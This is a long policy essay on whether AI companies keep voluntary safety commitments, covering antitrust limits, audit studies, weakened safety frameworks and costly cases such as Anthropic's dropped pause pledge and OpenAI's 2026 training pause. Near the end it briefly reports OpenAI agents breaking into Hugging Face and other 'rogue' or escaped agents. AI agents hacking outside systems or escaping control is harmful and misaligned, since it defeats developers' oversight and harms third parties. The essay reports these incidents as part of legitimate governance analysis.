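Standards written by the largest developers may shut out smaller ones, even if nobody intends it. A $2 million audit is 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 10 percent for one that earns $20 million. Some people in the industry feared that the proposed standards authority would become such a barrier, especially for developers of open models.

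The organizers did not expect to evaluate Meta or most open-model developers in the first round, though they might later if those models became capable enough. That would spare smaller companies the cost, but could also leave them subject to standards that others wrote. The EU code handles the cost better, because its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Tying duties to a model's capability is fairer than exempting every small company, since a small company can build a dangerous model. Giving smaller developers and independent researchers seats on the committee that sets the threshold would address the complaint that others write the standards.

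Joint promises also raise a legal problem that separate ones mostly avoid. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay their products resembles an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not excuse such a promise. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their agreement not to compete on price by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

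Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, but not when companies use them against a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from an antitrust claim.

Shared methods for testing, reporting and auditing therefore carry much less legal risk than a joint pause. A White House invitation does not by itself make an agreement lawful, so companies that want to slow down together would probably need an exemption or a law requiring the slowdown. Advocates can safely ask three companies separately for an audit, but they could become part of an unlawful agreement if they carry private assurances about release dates from one company to another.

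### A common minimum with additions

Many advocates will want to combine the approaches by asking every company for the same minimum and then asking each for something more. The three federal bills would do this, since none of them overrides stronger state rules. In the invented example, a one-week minimum plus additions could still reach 18 weeks, and outsiders would have at least one figure to compare.

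The White House accord now provides a common minimum for audits, because its signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors. An advocate can also ask all six signatories to publish the auditors' reports, which the accord's published terms do not commit them to do. Further requests can then differ by company, as the first steps in the three audit letters do. Advocates should make the common request to Microsoft and Amazon too, because otherwise those companies will have avoided an audit by staying out of the accord.

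Companies can easily come to treat the minimum as the most they need to do. A company that has met it can say that it follows the industry standard and that asking for more is unfair. Companies may even agree among themselves not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so.

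Additions can also be worthless if they only list what a company already does or plans to do. Anthropic might add a report it was going to publish anyway, and Google a test it already runs. Asking each company what it will do differently, and from what date, exposes most of these additions. The common text should also say that it sets a minimum and give a date for revising it, so that an addition that has worked at one company for a year can become a requirement for the rest.

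## How many commitments AI companies have kept

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have checked whether AI companies kept several of their joint pledges, mostly by looking for public evidence that each signatory had done what it promised. The results differed widely between companies, and for many promises, the company had published nothing.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 pledge. They divided its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole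 team settled the rest.

One indicator was whether a company had kept its promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", a phrase the White House never defined. The researchers required a company to identify such a team and to show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because their teams assessed models before launch and could use a full range of tools to block malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics team but did not show that the team had any power, so it scored zero. OpenAI, which had the highest total score, also scored zero on this indicator.

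| Signed | Share of the 30 indicators met | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 43% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The paper reports an average of 44.6 percent for the September group, slightly higher than the average calculated from its own company scores. The average for all sixteen companies was just over 50 percent. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, so its low score may partly reflect a lack of time.

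The results also varied by promise. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92 percent, but half of them received full credit because they didn't make audio or image models. The other half averaged 84 percent. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent for this promise, but eleven zeros, three scores of two-thirds and two of one-third work out to 17.)

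The researchers did not always accept companies' claims. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to report flaws, but it got no point because it had not specified that its reward program covered its AI systems. The researchers were generous in other cases. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

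Wang and colleagues concluded that officials should tailor commitments to each company, or at least to its role in the industry. They argued that it made little sense to ask companies that largely do not develop models to strengthen their protection of model weights. That explains some of the zeros, but Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI all developed their own models and also scored zero. The researchers' argument supports tailoring the content of a request to what a company does, but it has no bearing on whether an advocate should vary the wording to suit a chief executive.

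### Frameworks published since Seoul

The central Seoul promise should be easier to check because each signatory agreed to publish a document by a fixed date. But the number of companies counted as keeping it depends on which documents the checker accepts.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline of February 10, 2025. It judged that ten had failed to publicly fulfill every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework that month, and xAI, which had published a draft. The group was therefore assessing whether the documents contained what the companies had promised, which takes more judgment than checking whether they exist.

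METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* only records whether a company has published a framework. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories at the time had published one. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were partial cases. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, for a total of eight, including all three Chinese signatories.

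In September 2026, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks and again found that twelve developers had one. Nineteen months after the original deadline, 60 percent of the signatories had therefore met the minimum by publishing a framework.

A company can also keep its promise to publish a framework but commit to very little in it. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks from 34 percent (Anthropic) down to 8 percent (Cohere), with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, which is a more attainable target. G42 came third with 24 percent, but the researchers' own organization, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework.

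### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight promises, including to detect such content, respond to it and tell the public what they were doing. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what they had reported. The center, a US law and policy institute, accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, so its results measure what the companies reported more than what they did.

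The signatories had three chances to report. In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner asked them what they had done, and 85 percent gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's own website that September. In December, the Brennan Center asked all 27 for anything they had not already reported, and 12 responded. Across all three, the reports covered an average of 66 percent of the eight promises.

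How AI companies answer surveys depends a lot on who is asking, and their better response to Warner fits that pattern. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and could cause problems for a company that ignored him. But he also asked first, and by December some companies may have felt they had nothing to add.

The reports also varied in quality. Google described specific actions, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but did not explain what the teams had done. The Brennan Center rated many answers like this as partly meeting a promise, which may be too generous, since a company could write the same sentence without changing anything.

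All 27 companies had signed the same text, but the center could not assess them all on every promise. Arm designs computer processors and has no platform to moderate, so the center marked the promises about content policies as not applicable to it. In the White House study, companies without audio or image models instead got full marks on promises about those models. If officials do not decide which promises apply to which company, the people who check the pledge have to decide later, and their choices change the scores.

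### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on their safety practices in general, not just their promises. The summer 2026 edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. The institute's staff collected the evidence from public documents and a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against one another. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential.

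The table shows the overall result and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a catastrophe on that scale.

| Company | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B− |
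| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. The institute appears to round down, so Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 and xAI failed by 0.05. Changes since the previous edition are also hard to interpret, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use.

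A company can receive a low grade without having broken a promise. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F for having no framework, but only Mistral had promised to publish one.

The index's most important finding on commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from their pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Seoul text allowed companies to revise their policies if they explained the changes, so a company that openly revises a voluntary policy has not necessarily broken it, but people who relied on the old pledge can no longer do so.

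Critics can fairly object that a group with a long record of campaigning on AI risk is not a neutral judge. Its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results by saying "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff," Axios reported. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, a policy that a careful company could disagree with.

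The objection matters most for grades that rest on opinion, such as those for existential safety, and less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts. The index also has the same top three companies as the White House study, though in a different order. Further down, rankings depend more on the method. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because they scored only what the frameworks said, and Google's framework relied more on discretionary wording.

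### Promises that change before anyone checks them

A company can comply fully with its current framework because it has removed the commitments it would have broken. To measure how often frameworks change in this way, Zhu compared each commitment across twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers. Zhu counted only substantive changes, such as changes to who must act, what triggers the action or how firmly the company is bound.

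The earlier versions contained about 540 commitments. In the next version, 230 of these had become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, 76 had become stronger, and roughly 230 had not changed in substance. Weakening therefore made up 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments but affected only about 43 percent of those commitments. The companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

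Readers who relied on the companies' own explanations would have missed much of this. Eight of the revisions came with a changelog or an announcement. In these, the companies failed to identify 64 percent of the substantive changes, or 30 percent if mentioning the general type of commitment that had changed counts as identifying it. By the stricter standard, they failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they were hiding anything, since the people who write a changelog may simply be more interested in what they have added.

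Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments and also classed most of the changes as weakenings: 77 and 78 percent, compared with 85 percent in Zhu's own coding of the same sample. However, all these models were made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. There is no similar count for other industries, so it is not known whether AI companies weaken their policies unusually often.

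Advocates should save a dated copy of any promise on the day the company makes it. A later check should use both that copy and the current text.

### Why a kept promise may prove little

All of these checks depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. If two companies each keep eight of ten promises, but one publishes evidence for all eight and the other for only four, they score 80 and 40 percent. Of the eight White House promises, only the one on public reporting required a company to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to publish, since a detailed account of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

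Researchers treat missing disclosures in different ways. Wang and colleagues scored them as zero, while the Future of Life Institute left investment in protecting model weights out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. The Brennan Center put "failure to report" and "no progress" in the same category. None of these choices is wrong, but a low score doesn't always mean that a company broke a promise.

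The opposite mistake is possible too, because a company can publish an impressive policy and not follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects cases in which The Midas Project believes this happened. Settling such disputes would take an auditor with access to the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, notes that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists. Signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, who could begin to fill that gap if the companies let them publish what they find.

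Even a complete record of what companies did would not show whether their pledges caused it. All sixteen White House signatories reported what their models could do, as they had promised, but a company has to do that anyway to sell a model. Three companies published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge they signed there cannot have been the reason. The Seoul pledge probably affected at least the timing of the frameworks that appeared in the month of its deadline, such as Meta's and Microsoft's, though these companies might have published something later without it.

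The companies that signed early may also have been different to begin with. The July 2023 signatories scored far better than the September group, although both had at least fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of those seven companies also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice partly meant to help companies comply. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, the same as four companies in the later group. Inflection is only one company, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early itself helped.

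### How to measure the effect of a pledge

To isolate the effect of a pledge, researchers need to know what similar companies did without one. They could use a difference-in-differences estimate, as McDonnell and colleagues did for social responsibility reports. Suppose the share of companies using outside testers rises from 40 to 70 percent among signatories, and from 30 to 50 percent among similar companies that nobody asked to sign. The pledge would account for 10 percentage points of the signatories' 30-point increase, provided both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

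That condition is hard to meet with AI companies, because there are few of them and the most careful may be the most willing to sign. Officials could avoid the problem by choosing each company's promises at random. For example, they might list twenty comparable practices and ask each of ten companies to commit to its own random selection of ten. An auditor would check all twenty practices at every company before the request and again a year later. The ten practices a company was not asked to promise would show roughly what it would have done without a promise, so a careful company would be compared with itself.

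The estimate would be too low if promising one practice led a company to adopt related ones, and too high if the company neglected practices it had not promised. Officials might also be unwilling to leave out a safety measure they thought urgent. They could instead request all twenty in two rounds, choosing at random which ten to request first, and compare the two sets before the second round.

Researchers could still attempt a rough version for the White House pledge. Nobody seems to have recorded the companies' practices before they signed, but archived web pages would show much of what they had published by June 2023. Researchers could also apply the same 30 indicators to Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral, which never signed, although Senator Warner had asked whether they would. Three companies are a very small comparison group, and the exercise would measure only disclosure, but it would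 show whether signatories disclosed more after signing and whether non-signatories also began to disclose more over the same period.

### Tailored and standard requests have not been compared

No published study appears to have tested whether AI companies are more likely to accept or keep a commitment when the request is tailored to them. Every pledge scored here used the same text for all signatories. In September 2024, however, the White House obtained separate promises from different companies on sexual images made or shared without consent. Wang and colleagues praise these promises because Meta's and Microsoft's reflected the different platforms they run, but they did not score whether either company had kept them.

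An advocate could run a small test of tailoring with the audit request. The core text would be the same for every company. The advocate would pair companies that seem about equally receptive, then toss a coin to decide which one gets the tailored opening and first step. The advocate should record whether each company agreed and whether an auditor found a year later that it had done what it promised. Otherwise the test might favor wording that gets companies to agree but not to follow through.

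With so few companies, one round of letters would provide only weak evidence. Suppose twelve companies received letters, and five of the six with tailored letters agreed, compared with two of the other six. If the wording made no difference and the same seven companies would have agreed anyway, dividing the twelve at random into two groups of six would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 24 percent of the time. Advocates would need to repeat the test with other requests and pool the results, or try it on the much larger number of companies that build products on other firms' models, though those results might not hold for Google or OpenAI.

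## What happened when a commitment became costly

Delaying a model or turning away a large customer costs an AI company far more than publishing test results, and several companies faced choices of that kind between 2023 and 2026. A receptive leader, a clear rule, outside attention or self-interest could explain each outcome, and usually more than one of these played a part.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

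In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

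The company said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It made one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

That exception later grew into a *competitor clause*, which lets a company relax a safeguard if a rival proceeds without it. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the world's risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

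On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the new version, the measures that would keep risks low became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic said "we cannot commit to following" them alone.

| Situation | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot meet its own safety standard | Pause training or delay release | Use equally strong interim measures, or withdraw the model; pause training of stronger ones until security is ready | No general promise to pause |
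| A rival is less careful | Keep the promise, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards after acknowledging the risk | Carry out its own plans; treat stricter measures as recommendations |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Keep the promise | Keep the promise | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All leading rivals are careful | Keep the promise | Keep the promise | Delay until it at least matches them |

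The two remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. They also don't cover a likely situation in which Anthropic is roughly level with a careless rival, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in the lead. If it were level, it could continue, although its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the risk report if the rival's conduct was a major part of the justification.

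The change is smaller than it looks if one takes the 2025 footnote seriously. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that the footnote had already made every commitment conditional in principle. What changed was the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, and it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. The protections it already had stayed in place. (Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to Anthropic's list of versions, so anyone quoting it should check the date.)

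### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's leaders expected the commitment to become costly before any model had forced the company to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that they saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as much.

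Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone, and that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) added that the US government had become less interested in safety rules and that test results were ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it also could not show that the risk was high.

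Karnofsky uses this ambiguity to answer people who hoped that a pause would alarm the world into acting. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. He argues that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be crying wolf, and that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

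Karnofsky also thinks the old promise distorted the company's judgment, because finding a model dangerous would halt the business, which gave everyone a reason not to find it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone who designs such promises, but it applies to any rule with painful consequences, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the measuring. The new policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

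The critics mostly accept that Anthropic should not have paused merely because it had said it would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. The critics object that people relied on the promise and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One researcher, Evan Hubinger, had scolded a skeptic, saying the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

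The company's own words support the critics here. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and did not describe that commitment as provisional. Karnofsky admits that people could easily think the promise was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He blames the original design and says he would have proposed something far less ambitious in 2023 if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonorable.

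Habryka thinks both sides are right: Anthropic should never have made the promise, was right to abandon it, and should still answer for breaking it. Williams and Freund also prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. They worry more that other developers will back away from their own commitments without adopting the new risk reports that accompanied Anthropic's change.

Dario Amodei ran Anthropic both when it made the promise and when it withdrew it, so a change of leader does not explain the outcome. The rule allowed the board to amend it after consulting the trust. Self-interest would explain the withdrawal well, since a long pause could have ruined the company, but it is hard to separate from sincere belief. Anthropic's leaders think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and anyone who believes that will usually see the same choice as best for both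 safety and the business.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and its computing promise

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

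Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both have safeguards that rate 10 on some scale, and a third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI's clause would let it lower its safeguards to just above 4. Anthropic's 2025 clause set no such minimum. Neither company could start lowering safeguards on its own, but one careless developer could release both from their promises. The more companies there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that one will be careless.

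A defender of a competitor clause would say that a safeguard achieves little once a similar model is available without it. That is often true of a model that helps novices with a known weapon, since a malicious user can switch to the unprotected model. It is less true of a model that might escape its developer's control, because each additional model of that kind adds to the risk. An advocate who cannot get the clause removed could ask the company to limit it to the first kind of danger and to restore the safeguard once the rival adopts one.

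The pressure was easier to see with OpenAI's earlier promise of computing power. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, and few people could have been better placed to ask for the computing power than Sutskever, who was OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist.

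In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, and lost his board seat. He and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike said that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported at the time that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to the promised share.

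The wording gave OpenAI room to argue that it had not broken the promise. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. Nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had to supply it evenly over the four years to July 2027 or could leave most of it to the end. OpenAI could also, in principle, have used the computing power for alignment work elsewhere in the company. It has not published figures that would show how much it has supplied.

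Self-interest probably explains most of this, because chips given to long-term research could not train or run products. But Sutskever's loss of power made the promise easier to ignore. His convictions had helped to win a large commitment, and no one else with comparable power seems to have defended it afterward.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had pledged, in its White House and Seoul commitments, to report publicly on the significant models it released and on its safety work. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models in the world, without a report. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available.

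A short report appeared on April 16, after 22 days, and a fuller one followed later that month. Neither promise contained a deadline, so Google's argument depended on what counts as a release. Google's definition served its own interests, since members of the public were already using the model.

To close this gap, the 60 British lawmakers who signed PauseAI's letter in August asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul, and that outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5.

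Both statements can be true, because Google could have tested the model thoroughly and still disclosed the results late. The letter arrived four months after the report, so it cannot have hastened publication. Reporters' questions in early April may have done so, since Google published its first report well before the model's general release in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, had been warning about AI's dangers for years, but his concern did not prevent the delay. A deadline in the original promise might have prevented it with very little burden on Google.

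### xAI's missed deadline

Elon Musk has probably warned publicly about AI for longer than any other company leader. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and supported a demanding California safety bill in 2024. His company xAI signed the Seoul commitments.

On February 10, 2025, the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, xAI published only a draft. It covered only future models not yet in development, and left out how the company would choose and apply protections. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the date had passed. In July xAI released Grok 4, its strongest model at the time, without a safety report. It published the framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after the deadline it had set for itself.

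Writing a policy demands much less of a company than a pause does, and here it mainly required the attention of a small staff in a hurry. Musk's convictions evidently did not make the policy a priority. Public criticism may have helped get it written, though it took three months. xAI may also have acted because it agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice at the end of July and would have needed a framework for that as well.

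### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic followed a rule that it later abandoned. The company could not show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was safely below the ASL-3 threshold for weapons, so it acted as though the model had crossed the threshold, as its policy required.

Anthropic had to run *classifiers*, smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers, on its own products and on those of partners that sold access to its models. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked and decide who should be exempt. Karnofsky writes that this took cooperation from people across the company who had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something much like the policy.

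Karnofsky helped invent such policies, so he has some reason to think well of them. But he openly states doubts that weaken his case, and he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic says the burden on its operations was "reasonable".

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. On May 14, eight days before releasing the model, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security requirements. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant threats mostly involved large numbers of users. This reasoning may be sound, and Karnofsky says that some staff had read the old standard as requiring something unrealistic. Still, Anthropic cannot expect outsiders to be impressed that it met a standard it had loosened so soon before the release.

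In this case, a rule seems to have mattered more than a leader. The rule set a demanding but possible goal, and a designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, tracked progress toward it across many departments. Meeting the standard was also in Anthropic's interest, because it let the company release its model on time.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

On the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening the company for keeping two other promises. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

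Two days later, Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that surveillance on that scale was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also threatened the company's business with other military contractors.

A leader's conviction matters more in this episode than in the others. Amodei could have accepted the Pentagon's wording and repeated its claim that existing law was protection enough. He also had support, since the limits were already company policy, many of Anthropic's researchers would have objected to dropping them, and the dispute drew intense press coverage. The stand may have brought Anthropic some customers and recruits, while OpenAI, which replaced it at the Pentagon, faced a public backlash. Nobody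 could have counted on either in February, when Hegseth was threatening to use the Defense Production Act.

Amodei's objection to unreliable weapons may not last as long as his objection to mass surveillance, because only the weapons objection depends on how good the models are, and it weakens as they improve. An advocate who wants the weapons limit to survive could ask Anthropic now what evidence of reliability the company would require before lifting it, and who would judge that evidence.

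### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI also promised in its framework that once a model reached the "Critical" level of danger, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted the passage on July 25, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was among those who cited the rule.

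Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Some of that work had resumed, but OpenAI said its largest planned run "remains on hold" while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

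OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training came at a bad time for the company. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. But Altman said the next model would still come out soon and the pause would affect only later releases.

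OpenAI may not have fully followed its rule. The framework called for a halt to further development, but OpenAI halted only one stage of training for a limited time and continued the smaller runs. Critics had also argued that the company might have crossed the line in July. Some online commenters suspected that the halt was marketing or an excuse for a disappointing training run, and Liu notes that outsiders had no way to tell whether they were right. OpenAI promised a technical report.

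The rule gave critics something precise to quote, and California law by then required OpenAI to follow its published framework. Attention was also unusually high. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a series of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and lawmakers' increased work on a bill for an AI "kill switch". OpenAI also had its own reasons, since another escaped agent could have harmed it more than losing two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Altman's explanation that the company had "always said" it would make this decision if capabilities outran safety. In the same week, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

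Anthropic first said that its models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September 2 the company had also temporarily stopped some advanced training. This was about six months after it withdrew its general promise to pause. The two companies took similar steps within weeks of each other under very different policies, which suggests that the hacking incidents mattered more than the policies' wording. The wording may still have affected the order, because the company with an explicit rule stopped first.

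Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would pause for a significant time because of such a policy. Two weeks is not long, so he may still be right. But the pause on the largest run had no announced end, and advocates now have a precedent they lacked then.

### Requests that depend on one executive

Amodei led Anthropic when it promised to pause, tightened its safeguards, defied the Pentagon and gave up the promise. His concern about AI did not obviously weaken in that time, so it cannot explain why the company kept some commitments and dropped one. Musk was also alarmed about AI, but his company did not finish a document on time. Altman, whom safety campaigners trust less than Amodei, ran the company that paused first.

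Whether the burden of keeping the promise had a foreseeable limit separates these cases better. Classifiers and a two-week halt were expensive but limited, while Anthropic's pause might have lasted for years. The Pentagon dispute is the exception, since nobody knew how far the government would go. The pattern is only suggestive, because these are a few well-known cases and companies may have quietly kept or broken many other promises.

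A sincere leader can also come to believe that breaking a promise serves the conviction behind it. Anthropic promised to pause to make the world safer, then concluded that pausing unilaterally would make it less safe. An advocate who had won the promise by appealing to Amodei's concern for safety would have had little reply, because the company cited the same concern when it withdrew the promise. His refusal to assist mass surveillance was harder to undo this way because it concerned what Anthropic itself would take part in, and OpenAI's willingness to supply the Pentagon did not make taking part any more acceptable.

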